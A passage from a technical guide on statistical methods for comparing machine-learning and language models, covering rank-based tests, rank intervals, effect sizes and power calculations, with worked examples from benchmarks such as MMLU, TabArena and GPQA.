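χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4]

If the models are equally good, every average rank should be near (k + 1)/2, and the term in brackets near zero. For the four variants of C4.5,

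χ² = (12 × 14)/(4 × 5) × [3.143² + 2.000² + 2.893² + 1.964² − 25] = 9.28

With k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, this gives p = 0.026. Iman and Davenport found the chi-squared version too conservative and proposed a correction:

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²) = (13 × 9.28)/(42 − 9.28) = 3.69

When there are no ties, this F equals the one from a repeated-measures ANOVA on the ranks. With 3 and 39 degrees of freedom, the threshold is 2.85 and p is about 0.02, so the four variants are not all equally good.

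Switching from ANOVA to the rank-based Friedman test often changes little. Demšar cites Friedman's 1940 comparison of the two tests on 56 problems. Only ANOVA found a significant difference in two of the problems, and only the Friedman test did in four.

For pairs of models, the Nemenyi test does with average ranks what Tukey's test does with average scores. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

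CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

The multiplier q depends on the number of models and is 2.569 for four models at the 0.05 level. The critical difference is 2.569 × √(20/84) = 1.25. The average ranks of the best and worst variants differ by 3.143 − 1.964 = 1.18, so no pair differs significantly, even though the Friedman test rejected the hypothesis that all four are equal.

A critical difference diagram places the models along a line by average rank, with the best on the right, and a bar joins any group of models that don't differ significantly. At the 0.05 level, one bar joins all four variants. At the 0.10 level, where the critical difference is 1.12, one bar joins C4.5 to C4.5+cf, and another joins C4.5+cf to the two variants that tune m. As with shared letters in a table of averages, a bar means only that the test found no significant difference.

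A researcher who planned from the start to compare each tuned variant only with plain C4.5 makes three comparisons instead of six. A Bonferroni correction for three comparisons lowers the critical difference to 1.17, and C4.5+m+cf is then significantly better than C4.5. With Holm's procedure, C4.5+m is also significantly better. The same average ranks can give zero, one or two significant differences, depending on the procedure and the comparisons planned.

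With few datasets, the Nemenyi test can detect only large differences in average rank. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven methods on six datasets, which gives a critical difference of 3.68. The largest possible gap, between a method that always comes first and one that always comes last, is 6. The critical difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of datasets, so halving it takes four times as many datasets.

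### What ranks discard

Suppose model A beats model C by 0.1 points on each of 14 datasets, and model B beats C by 10 points on each. The sign test gives the same p-value for both comparisons, 2 × (1/2)¹⁴ = 0.0001. So does the exact Wilcoxon test, because it only ranks the differences within each comparison by size. Ranking each pair of models separately also gives average ranks of 1 and 2 in both cases. A reader who sees only the ranks and the p-value can't tell whether the improvement is large enough to justify switching models.

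Ranks can also hide a serious weakness. A model that narrowly beats its rival on 30 datasets but fails badly on 10 has the better average rank, although many users would prefer the rival.

### The dispute over average ranks

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object to the Nemenyi test and similar tests because the average ranks of two models depend on which other models are in the comparison, so the test result for that pair does too.

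In their first example, model A scores 50 on ten datasets and 80 on another ten, and model B does the reverse. Compared on their own, the two are even (p = 1). The example then adds three models, C, D and E. On the first ten datasets, all three score between A and B, so B ranks four places above A. On the other ten, none of the three scores between them, so A ranks only one place above B. On average, B is now 1.5 ranks ahead. The critical difference with Bonferroni's correction is 1.4, so B's lead counts as statistically significant.

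This could happen in an ordinary paper that compares a new algorithm with an established one and includes three weaker variants of the new one. Suppose the new and established algorithms each beat the other on ten of 20 datasets. When the established algorithm wins, it ranks one place above the new one, but when it loses, it also ranks below all three variants. The new algorithm again comes out 1.5 ranks ahead on average.

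Adding models to a comparison can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, the sign test detected a difference between two models 94% of the time. After three much better models were added, a test based on average ranks detected it only 4.6% of the time. The added models always ranked in the top three, so the gap in average rank between the original two stayed the same. But the threshold for a significant gap is calculated as if all orders of the five models were equally likely, which raises it by a factor of √5.

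Benavoli and colleagues then tested seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. Two of these were naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, a more elaborate version of it. When they were compared in a pool with two of the other classifiers, the difference between them was significant in seven of the ten possible pools. With three of the other classifiers, it was significant in nine of the ten. The Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.0002 for this pair whichever other classifiers are present.

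The same problem arises in voting, with datasets as the voters and models as the candidates. *What are the best systems?* (2022) notes that ranking systems by the sum of their ranks is Borda's count, an election method in which voters rank all the candidates. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) finds that on leaderboards that use the mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats, adding or removing other models can change the order of two models. Counting the datasets on which one model does at least as well as another avoids this, because the count depends only on those two models' results.

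As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose comparing each pair of models with a Wilcoxon or sign test and correcting for the number of pairs. Some researchers soon adopted this approach. Large, Lines and Bagnall (2017), in *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)*, replaced the Nemenyi test with pairwise Wilcoxon tests and Holm's correction to decide which classifiers to group together.

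The correction makes the results depend somewhat on the pool again. A pair's p-value stays the same, but its threshold depends on the number of models and, under Holm, on the other p-values. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) combined a core set of four classifiers with different sets of four others and found that the significant differences within the core changed. It argues against correcting at all, which would make the results stable but let false positives accumulate. Dependence on the pool is still easier to handle here than with average ranks, because a reader who has the uncorrected p-values can apply any correction. For example, the naive Bayes pair's p-value of 0.0002 would remain significant under Bonferroni in any pool of up to about 22 classifiers.

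The Wilcoxon test also assumes that differences are comparable across datasets, so that a gap of 0.063 on lymphography counts as larger than one of 0.009 on voting. Part of the reason for using ranks is to avoid this assumption, and the Friedman test does so by comparing scores only within a dataset. The Wilcoxon test also assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed. The sign test makes neither assumption but has much less power.

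Pairwise tests may not produce a ranking. Suppose that on 60 datasets three models finish in the order A, B, C on 20, B, C, A on another 20, and C, A, B on the rest. Each model has an average rank of 2, but A beats B on 40 datasets, B beats C on 40, and C beats A on 40. By the sign test, each of these results has p = 0.013, and all three remain significant after Holm's correction, so every model is significantly better than one model and significantly worse than another.

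The remedy doesn't make up for having too few datasets either. Of the six pairs of C4.5 variants, plain C4.5 and C4.5+m have the smallest p-value, which is 0.011 with the formula above and 0.007 in an exact test that leaves out the two ties. Holm's first threshold is 0.0083, so even this pair differs significantly only in the exact test.

### Putting magnitude back into ranks

Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, propose multiplying each rank by a weight that depends on how far the model's score is from the best and the worst on that dataset:

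weight = (best − worst)/(score − worst)

The best model has a weight of 1, and a model's weight rises as its score approaches the worst score. The formula would divide by zero for the worst model, so that model gets the largest of the other weights plus the largest jump between successive weights. A model's MARS score is its average weighted rank, and lower is better.

The first of their six synthetic scenarios has three methods and 40 datasets. The last two columns follow from the accuracies and the formulas:

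| Method | Accuracy on 20 datasets | Accuracy on the other 20 | Average rank | MARS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 1.52 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 9.80 |

On the first 20 datasets, B ranks second with a weight of 0.65/0.20 = 3.25, so its weighted rank is 6.5. On the others, A ranks second with a weight of only 0.65/0.64 = 1.02, so its weighted rank is 2.03. The two methods therefore have different MARS values despite having the same average rank, and most people would agree that A is better.

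Rajabinasab and colleagues say that A and B look statistically indistinguishable in the standard analysis, which in their comparison uses pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. But with these accuracies, the Wilcoxon test detects a difference that the average rank misses. It gives a p-value below 0.01 in favour of A, because A's wins are all larger than its losses, and the result survives Holm's correction.

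MARS also has its own critical difference, which is Nemenyi's multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the weighted ranks to the spread of ordinary ranks. In this scenario, the critical difference is 3.5 if the spread is the standard deviation of all the weighted ranks, and 2.24 if it is the standard deviation of the three averages. The gap of 2.2 between A and B is smaller than both, so it is not significant in either case.

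In the sixth scenario, with eight methods on 40 datasets, MARS finds no significant difference between methods with true accuracies of 0.92 and 0.85. This is a false negative, because the 7-point difference is built into the simulation. Rajabinasab and colleagues consider the result realistic because random noise could occasionally reverse the methods' order, but with the noise they added, that would happen on fewer than 1% of datasets.

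The weights also depend on the pool of models, perhaps more than ordinary ranks do. In the second scenario, A narrowly beats B on 30 datasets but scores only 0.10 on the other ten, where a third method, C, scores 0.08. A is so close to the worst score on those ten that its weight there is 43.5 and its overall MARS score is 22.5. If C had scored 0.05, A's MARS score would be 9.75, even with A's and B's scores unchanged.

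With only two models, MARS doesn't measure magnitude, because the winner always gets 1 and the loser always gets 4, whether the gap is 0.1 points or 10. Rajabinasab and colleagues don't test MARS on real benchmarks or measure its false-positive rate, and they advise relying on the Wilcoxon and Holm results for a strict test. Reporting the median difference in the original scores alongside those results would show magnitude more simply.

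### Rank intervals

Another approach is to report a range of plausible ranks for each model. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, do this first for each dataset, or task, and then for a new task.

In the first stage, paired t-tests compare a model with each of the others on one task, in both directions. Holm's procedure then limits the chance of any false positive to 2.5% in each direction. Suppose three of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and seven are significantly worse. If those ten results are correct, at least three models rank above it and at least seven below it, so its true rank is between 4 and 8. (Neuhof and Benjamini number the ranks from the worst model upwards, but here 1 is the best.) This interval can miss the true rank only if at least one of the significant results is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

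Simpler methods fail when models are tied. If ten models are equally good, each could take any rank from 1 to 10, so a correct interval for each must include all ten ranks. The usual bootstrap ranks the models in each resample and keeps the middle 95% of each model's ranks. A model that happened to do well on the original items will also do well in most resamples, so its interval rarely reaches rank 10. In simulations with ties, the Holm-based intervals contained the true ranks 98.4% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the bootstrap. Without ties, the figures were 99.9% and 98.4%.

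The second stage predicts a model's rank on a new task. It sorts the lower ends of the model's intervals on all the tasks, does the same with the upper ends, and takes one value from each list. With 51 tasks and an allowed error of 50% at this stage, it takes the 13th smallest lower end and the 39th smallest upper end. If the new task comes from the same population as the others, the lower end of its interval is equally likely to fall in any of 52 positions among the 51 existing ones. The chance that it falls below the 13th is therefore at most 13/52, or 25%, and so is the chance that the upper end falls above the 39th. Adding the 5% error from the first stage gives a total error of at most 55%.

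Neuhof and Benjamini used these settings for 44 models on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a benchmark for predictions from tables of data. This guarantees only that an interval will contain the model's rank on a new dataset at least 45% of the time. In simulations with the same 50% setting, average coverage ranged from about 69% to 99%. With 51 datasets, the method could guarantee coverage of up to about 91%, but the intervals would be much wider.

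TabArena itself ranks models by Elo, a rating based on wins against other models. One version of k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that bases its predictions on similar cases, has a higher Elo than five other models. But the rank intervals place every version consistently at the bottom, so Neuhof and Benjamini expect all of them to do worst on new datasets too.

Two of the leading models, CAT (boosted decision trees) and REALMLP (a neural network), have identical rank intervals for a new dataset, but their intervals differ on the existing datasets. REALMLP's are narrower on regression tasks, which predict a number, and CAT's are narrower on tasks with more than two classes. Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that REALMLP is likely to beat CAT on a new regression dataset. The widths alone don't support this conclusion, because a narrow interval means only that a model's rank is well determined,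 and that rank could be low.

The TabArena intervals may also be too narrow. The t-tests treat the 9 or 30 cross-validation results on each dataset as independent, but their training data overlap, so the tests can produce too many significant differences.

The rank intervals depend on what the researcher treats as the sample. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows this with 15 language models, each of which answered 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 versions of the prompt. Treating each model's 570,000 answers as independent narrows every interval to a single rank, but treating the 57 subjects as the sample, which is necessary for claims about new subjects, gives overlapping intervals in which three models could rank fourth.

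Someone who picks the winner after seeing the ranking also needs intervals that are all correct together with 95% probability, not just a 95% interval for one model. These intervals are wider because Holm's correction then covers every pair at once. Checking a leaderboard while results are still coming in adds more chances for error. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and recalculated their rank intervals 200 times during the evaluation. At least one interval was wrong at some point in 30% to 51% of the simulations, depending on the method, instead of the intended 5%. Their alternative starts with every possible order of the models, including ties, and permanently removes an order once there is enough evidence against it. The remaining orders give intervals that are valid at every check.

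Rank intervals can also account for the size of a difference between models. Neuhof and Benjamini do this by testing whether one model is better than another by more than a chosen margin, rather than whether it is better at all. With a margin of 2 percentage points on MMLU, the intervals overlap even when all 570,000 answers are treated as independent. Many of the ranks that were certain without the margin depended on differences too small to matter by that standard.

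## How large is the difference?

An effect size measures how large a difference is, and the simplest one is the raw gap between two scores. In the prompt comparison on 500 questions, the old prompt scored 80% and the new one 84%, a gap of 4 points with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 6.8. Most other effect sizes divide the gap by another quantity so that readers can compare results from tests with different scales. The result depends heavily on the divisor, and several measures with different divisors share a name.

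### Points, percentages and errors

The relative reduction in errors divides the gap by the old error rate:

(new accuracy − old accuracy)/(1 − old accuracy) = 0.04/0.20 = 20%

The number of right answers rose from 400 to 420 out of 500, so accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, from 80% to 84%. That is 5% more right answers and, because wrong answers fell from 100 to 80, 20% fewer wrong ones. A writer could report any of these figures as the improvement, so "a 5% improvement" is unclear unless the writer says what the 5% refers to.

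A one-point gain in accuracy often matters more at 95% than at 75% because, as Williams noted, it removes a fifth of the errors instead of one in 25. Employees who spend their day correcting a model's mistakes would have a fifth less work at 95%, but only slightly less at 75%. However, both gains prevent 100 errors in every 10,000 answers, so they are worth the same if each error costs the same amount of money.

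Relative reductions in error can mislead when accuracy is close to 100%. A model that goes from 998 to 999 right answers out of 1,000 has halved its errors by getting one more question right.

### Cohen's d

Cohen's d is the gap divided by a standard deviation. For separate samples of equal size, the divisor is the pooled standard deviation of the scores, √((s₁² + s₂²)/2). The right-or-wrong scores of the two prompts have standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.37, which pool to 0.38, so d = 0.04/0.38 = 0.10.

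The paired version divides by the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences instead. That was 0.314 in the example, so the paired d is 0.13. Multiplying it by √n gives the paired t-statistic, which is why a tiny effect becomes statistically significant on a test with enough items.

If both sets of scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, the two versions are related by

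paired d = unpaired d/√(2(1 − r))

The paired and unpaired versions of d are equal when r is 0.5, and the paired version is larger when r is higher. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives an example with invented ratings for two films, averaging 8.7 and 7.7 out of 10. If different people rated each film, d is 1.13. If the same ten people rated both, the same ratings give a paired d of 1.50.

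The discrepancy can be far larger for models. In the example with three models on four datasets, B beats A by an average of 2 points. Each model's scores vary by about 30 points between easy and hard datasets, so the pooled standard deviation is 13.2 and d is 0.15. But B's lead has a standard deviation of only 0.82 across datasets, so the paired d is 2.45.

Some researchers regard the paired d as an overestimate, because correlation between the scores makes a difference easier to detect without making it bigger. Lakens thinks the choice of effect size depends on the question. For example, assuming normally distributed ratings, the first of two films has a 79% chance of getting the higher rating if two randomly chosen people rate one film each, but a 93% chance if one person rates both.

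d tends to be too large in small samples. The usual correction multiplies the unpaired d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of scores, and the result is called Hedges' g. For the 20 film ratings, it lowers d from 1.13 to 1.08. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in d, whose 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 2.06.

### Where "small", "medium" and "large" come from

The psychologist Jacob Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He meant these values mainly for planning studies in the behavioral sciences when nobody knew how large an effect to expect, and *A power primer* (1992) lists the sample sizes needed to detect each with 80% power. Standardized measures are still useful for planning sample sizes. A paired test needs about 7.85/d² items for 80% power, so detecting the prompt's paired d of 0.13 takes about 480 questions.

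Cohen illustrated the labels with differences between groups of people. The average heights of 15- and 16-year-old girls differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, and those of 13- and 18-year-olds by about 0.8. The standard deviation in these examples describes how much people's heights naturally vary. Model scores have no single natural spread, because the researcher decides whether to measure variation between items, training runs or datasets.

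Suppose a team trains two model designs several times each, and each design's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs. If one design is half a point better on average, Cohen's d is 0.5/0.1 = 5, over six times the 0.8 threshold for "large". Almost any run of the better design will therefore beat any run of the other, but the high d doesn't make the half point more useful. If the models score about 80% and the team instead divides by the standard deviation of single answers, which is about 40 points, the same gap gives a d of about 0.0125.

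Lakens calls the thresholds arbitrary and points out that an intervention with a d of only 0.1 would be very important if it reliably reduced suicides. Lakens recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature and explaining its practical consequences. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (Glaser, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such a comparison for a given field. For machine learning, the collected effects would all have to use the same divisor.

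A large d can also come from a flaw in the scores. On the mouse videos, Williams compared two classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, by the logarithm of the probability that each assigned to the correct label. Logistic regression scored better, with a "medium" paired d of 0.53 and a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹. But a support vector machine's raw outputs are not reliable as probabilities. After rescaling all the classifiers' outputs to correct for this, Williams could no longer conclude that the two differed in practice.

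### Measures for right-or-wrong scores

Cohen's h compares two accuracies after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

The stretching makes the standard error nearly the same at every accuracy. For small gaps, h is close to the gap divided by √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single answer, so h behaves like an unpaired d. For accuracies of 84% and 80%, h is 0.10. Going from 95% to 96% gives an h of 0.048, about twice the 0.023 for going from 75% to 76%.

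The labels for h are the same as for d, and they are poorly suited to model comparisons. To reach a "small" h of 0.2, a model with 80% accuracy would have to improve to 87.3%. A model with 95% accuracy would have to improve to 98.4%, which means removing more than two thirds of its errors.

Cohen's g is for paired answers and uses only the discordant items. With b gains and c losses,

g = b/(b + c) − 1/2 = 35/50 − 1/2 = 0.20

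The thresholds for Cohen's g are 0.05 (small), 0.15 (medium) and 0.25 (large), so 0.20 counts as medium. The paired odds ratio, b/c = 35/15 = 2.33, contains the same information in another form.

Neither measure shows how many items changed. Suppose the 35 gains and 15 losses came from a test of 5,000 questions instead of 500, and the old prompt again scored 80%. McNemar's test, which also uses only the discordant items, gives the same result for both tests:

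| Measure | What it divides by | 500 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | Nothing | 4 points | 0.4 points |
| Relative reduction in errors | Old error rate | 20% | 2% |
| Unpaired d | Standard deviation of single answers | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Cohen's h | Roughly the same, through the arcsine | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Paired d | Standard deviation of the differences | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Cohen's g | Number of discordant items | 0.20 | 0.20 |
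| Paired odds ratio | Number of losses | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| McNemar's p-value | – | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The gap is ten times smaller on the longer test, but g and the paired odds ratio don't change. The paired d shrinks only about threefold, because the differences also vary less when most of them are zero.

The gap equals twice g times the share of discordant items, so in the 500-question test it is 2 × 0.20 × 10% = 4 points. Williams's comparison on sentences that mix two languages shows how much this share can matter. For Turkish and English, the two models were 15.7 points apart with a g of 0.18, slightly below the 0.20 for the prompts, because 44% of the sentence pairs were discordant, compared with only 10% of the questions in the prompt test. For Danish and English, the gap was 3.9 points, almost the same as between the prompts, but g was only 0.055.

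On very small tests, g can reach its maximum by luck. The 20-item test with four gains and no losses has a g of 0.5 and an infinite paired odds ratio, but its exact p-value is 0.125.

Another odds ratio uses the two totals and ignores the pairing. The odds of a right answer were 400 to 100 with the old prompt and 420 to 80 with the new one, so this odds ratio is 5.25/4 = 1.31. When a paper reports "an odds ratio" for a prompt change like this one, the figure could be 1.31 or 2.33, and a reader can't tell from either that the number of right answers rose by 5%.

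### Shares of variance

With three or more models there is no single gap to divide, so researchers often use the sums of squares (SS) from an ANOVA to report what share of the variation in scores the models explain. Eta squared divides by the total:

eta squared = SS(models)/SS(total) = 18.67/1466.67 = 0.013

These are the sums of squares for the three models on four datasets. Partial eta squared leaves the variation between datasets out of the denominator:

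partial eta squared = SS(models)/(SS(models) + SS(residual)) = 18.67/(18.67 + 7.33) = 0.72

The choice of model thus accounts for 1.3% of the variation when the total includes differences between easy and hard datasets, and 72% when it excludes them. Lakens gives Cohen's thresholds for small, medium and large eta squared as 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14, so the same data show either a small effect or a very large one. The thresholds were not designed for repeated measures, and applying them to partial eta squared makes little sense here.

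Many papers omit partial eta squared, but for a design like this one a reader can calculate it from F and the two degrees of freedom:

partial eta squared = F × df₁/(F × df₁ + df₂)

Mandujano Reyes compared six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and found F(5, 7480) = 4.45, which gives a partial eta squared of 22.25/7502.25 = 0.003. This is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect, yet the best model scored 5.3 percentage points higher than the worst, or about 79 more correct answers.

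The result is so low because each score is a single answer. Whether a weak model gets one multiple-choice question right is hard to predict, so the residual is huge. Averaging the answers within each of the 14 subjects before the ANOVA would remove most of this noise. If every subject had the same number of questions and the models' true leads were the same in every subject, F would stay at about 4.45 but the residual degrees of freedom would fall from 7,480 to 65. Partial eta squared would then be about 0.25:

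| Data | What one score is | Largest gap | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four datasets | Accuracy on a dataset | 3 points | 0.72 |
| Six models, 1,497 questions | One answer | 5.3 points | 0.003 |
| The same six models, averaged by subject | Accuracy on a subject | 5.3 points | About 0.25 |

Eta squared and its partial version are also too high on average, because noise alone makes the models' averages differ. With three equally good models on four datasets, partial eta squared would average df₁/(df₁ + df₂) = 2/8 = 0.25, well above the threshold for "large". Omega squared corrects for this by subtracting the variation expected from noise:

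omega squared = (SS(effect) − df(effect) × MS(error))/(SS(total) + MS(error))

Here MS(error) is the residual mean square. This formula is for designs without repeated measures. For repeated measures, Lakens replaces the MS(error) in the denominator with the mean square for subjects, which here are datasets. The three-model example then gives (18.67 − 2.44)/(1466.67 + 480.22) = 0.008, compared with an eta squared of 0.013.

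### Comparing design choices in pathology

Omega squared can help when a study varies several design choices at once. In *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-5 reads digital microscope slides, which are too large to fit into the model whole. They cut square patches out of each slide and varied their size, magnification and number. They also varied whether the model saw all the patches together or judged each one separately, in which case a majority vote decided the answer. They first tried the resulting 72 combinations on 100 slides, 20 from each of five sets of questions.

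Weihrauch and colleagues ran an ANOVA on the accuracies of these combinations and used omega squared to see which choices explained most of the variation. They did not treat the ANOVA as a significance test, because the accuracies were not independent, which would make the p-values unreliable. Every combination used the same slides, and the votes with 10 and 20 patches reused answers from the runs with 30. The researchers could still use the shares of variance to choose what to test next, and they pursued only the largest and most consistent effect, the advantage of showing all the patches together. On the full benchmark of 934 questions, showing the patches together raised the score on all five sets, by 2.1 to 12.5 points.

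A second ANOVA covered the 36 combinations in which the model saw the patches together. Patch size and magnification explained most of the variation in identifying organs, and only 12% was left as residual. In grading prostate cancer, 80% was residual. A reader who saw only these shares might conclude that the setup hardly matters for cancer grading. The raw scores suggest otherwise:

| Task | Setup from earlier studies | Best combination | Gain |
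|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the organ | 38.1% | 71.6% | 33.5 points |
| Grading prostate cancer | 21.5% | 31.0% | 9.5 points |

The two kinds of figure cover slightly different changes. The earlier setup used majority voting, and switching to joint viewing accounts for 5.7 of the 9.5 points in cancer grading. Some of the rest may be luck, because the best combination is the highest scorer of 36 on the same slides.

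A factor's share of the variance also depends on which settings the researchers try. The number of patches explained little of the variance, but it ranged only from 10 to 30. If the study had included a single patch, the number of patches might well have explained much more, even though GPT-5 would respond to 10, 20 or 30 patches in the same way.

To check whether the gains carried over, Weihrauch and colleagues picked one balanced setup and compared it with small, highly magnified patches on 185 slides from a separate collection. Each model saw its patches together. Gemini 3 Flash gained 23.4 points, Qwen 3.5 Plus 7.2 and GPT-5 3.8. Gemini's gain is far too large to be noise. GPT-5's is smaller than its unpaired standard error of about 4.1 points, so these slides alone don't show that the new setup helps GPT-5.

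### Several metrics at once

Many tests score each answer in several ways, such as its similarity to a reference answer and the share of names in it that are correct. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, describe a program that compares systems on all such metrics together. It reports an effect size with each p-value: d for unpaired numerical scores, h for unpaired right-or-wrong scores, and paired d for paired scores of either kind. Ackerman and colleagues chose paired d over Cohen's g because paired d shows which system is better and is easier to average with the other measures.

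The program combines results from several datasets by taking a weighted average of their effect sizes, giving more weight to those with a smaller standard deviation in the denominator. Using effect sizes lets it combine a metric that runs from 0 to 1 with one that runs from 0 to 100, but nobody can convert the average back into points on either scale.

The program can also count an effect as significant if it exceeds the threshold for "medium" or "large", and Ackerman and colleagues apply the same thresholds to all their measures. But in the three-model example, B's 2-point lead over A would be below both thresholds using the unpaired d (0.15) and well above both using the paired d (2.45).

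A demonstration of the program compares 15 code-writing models, using three metrics and four programming languages. After combining the p-values across languages, all 105 pairs of models differ significantly. These include CodeGemma-7B and CodeLlama-7B, whose plain averages are 57.83% and 57.68%. The method for combining p-values tests only whether two models differ in at least one language, so a significant result doesn't mean that the same model is better in all four.

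Standardizing the scores before averaging them can change the ranking. The program rescales each metric by its mean and standard deviation over all the models. Stable Code 3B then ranks above Granite-34B, although its plain average is 0.44 points lower. A team that cares most about one metric should look at the gap on that metric before any combined score.

### What to report

The raw gap and its interval should come first, because a reader can compare them directly with the cost of switching models. For the prompt change, a full report fits in two sentences: "The new prompt answered 84% of the 500 questions correctly and the old one 80%, a gain of 4 points (95% interval 1.2 to 6.8). With the new prompt, 35 answers changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong." With these numbers, a reader can calculate every measure in this section that applies to two prompts.

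A standardized measure is worth adding if someone will use it to plan another test or to combine results from different scales. The report should state its denominator, as in "d = 0.13, dividing by the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences". For an ANOVA, the report should give each model's accuracy and the intervals for the important differences between models. It should also say whether any eta squared is partial and whether each score comes from one answer or an average. If there are several metrics, the report should give the difference and interval for each in its own units before any combined score.

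## When is a significant difference too small to matter?

Almost any two models differ significantly on a test with enough items, while a short test misses differences that would change a decision. Before running the test, a team can guard against both errors by calculating the smallest difference the test could detect.

### The smallest detectable gap

Write σ for the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between two models. The standard error of the gap is σ/√N, and a gap is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap is as likely to fall below that threshold as above it, so the power is only 50%. For a power of 80%, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The smallest gap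 that the test detects with 80% power is therefore

(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√N = 2.8σ/√N

For right-or-wrong scores, σ² is the share of discordant items minus the square of the gap, so it nearly equals that share when two models are close. In the example with two prompts and 500 questions, 10% of the items were discordant and σ² was 0.098. The table uses σ² = 0.1, and its last two columns assume a true gap of 2 points.

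| Items | Smallest significant gap | Smallest gap detected with 80% power | Chance of a significant result | Average size of the significant gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 15% | 5.5 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 29% | 3.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 81% | 2.2 points |
| 12,000 | 0.6 points | 0.8 points | Over 99% | 2.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | Over 99% | 2.0 points |

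A team that would switch models only for a gain of at least 2 points needs about 2,000 items. With 100,000 items, it would also detect a gain of about 0.3 points, which is too small to make it switch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating the number of items needed before commissioning an evaluation. If that number is already fixed, the team can calculate the smallest gain it can detect, allowing some margin because its estimate of σ comes from a small pilot.

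Short tests can lead to the opposite error, in which a difference that may be large enough to matter is not statistically significant. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) tested whether a model benefits from seeing another model's draft answer. GPT-5-mini answered 198 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, twice, once after reviewing a real draft by a weaker model and once after reviewing an empty placeholder in the same format. It got 157 right with the real drafts and 148 with the placeholders, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. It got 16 questions right only with the real draft and 7 only with the placeholder, which gives p = 0.095, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

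Ning and colleagues describe the effect of a weak draft's content on such multiple-choice tests as near zero. But for the first pair of models, the 95% interval for this gap runs from −0.2 to 9.3 points, and the comparison had 80% power to detect only gaps of at least 6.7 points. A second pair lost 3.0 points with real drafts, so the average over both pairs is small, but a team that uses the first pair can't conclude that the drafts don't help. Detecting a gap of 4.5 points with 80% power would take about 430 questions.

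*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories drift when different language models use them, found a nonsignificant difference of 0.009 on 172 items, where the smallest detectable difference was about 0.033. The paper concludes that the result fits a small true effect at least as well as no effect, and that telling them apart would take 10 to 15 times as many items.

### Why significant gaps from short tests are too large

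The last column of the table shows that when power is low, significant results tend to exaggerate the true gap. On 200 items, only observed gaps above 4.4 points are significant. If the true gap is 2 points, every significant result in the right direction is more than twice that size, and these results average 5.5 points. Each calculation is correct, but readers who see only the significant results miss the smaller ones that would bring the average down.

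The new prompt's 4-point gain on 500 questions could overstate the true gain. If the true gain were 2 points, the gains that reached significance on a test of that length would average 3.7 points. The best check is to run both prompts again on new questions and report the second difference whether or not it is significant.

Exaggeration also affects planning. A team that uses the gap from a small significant study to calculate how many items a follow-up study needs will choose too few. If the gap is 5.5 points in the small study and the true gap is 2, the team will plan for about an eighth of the items it needs.

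### The resolution ratio

Kotawala applies the power calculation to published leaderboards. The resolution ratio is the number of items on a test divided by the number needed for 80% power if the true gap equalled the observed one. It equals (z/2.8)², where z is the observed gap divided by its standard error, so it reaches 1 when the gap is 2.8 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.005. Kotawala calls pairs with a ratio below 1 unresolved, so a difference can be significant at the 0.05 level and still be unresolved.

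Comparing five open models on four tests gives 40 pairs, of which 11 were unresolved. The 11 were all seven pairs within 2 points of each other and four of the ten pairs between 2 and 5 points apart. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved. One of these pairs, the eighth and ninth models, differs significantly (p = 0.008), but resolving its 0.86-point gap would take 13,086 questions, and the test has 12,032.

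The number of questions needed to detect a gap between two models depends on how often they disagree, as well as on the size of the gap. The second and third models are 1.7 points apart and disagree on only 360 of the 12,032 questions, so 778 questions would be enough to detect the gap. The fifth and sixth are 1.9 points apart but disagree on 3,134, so detecting their gap would take 5,787.

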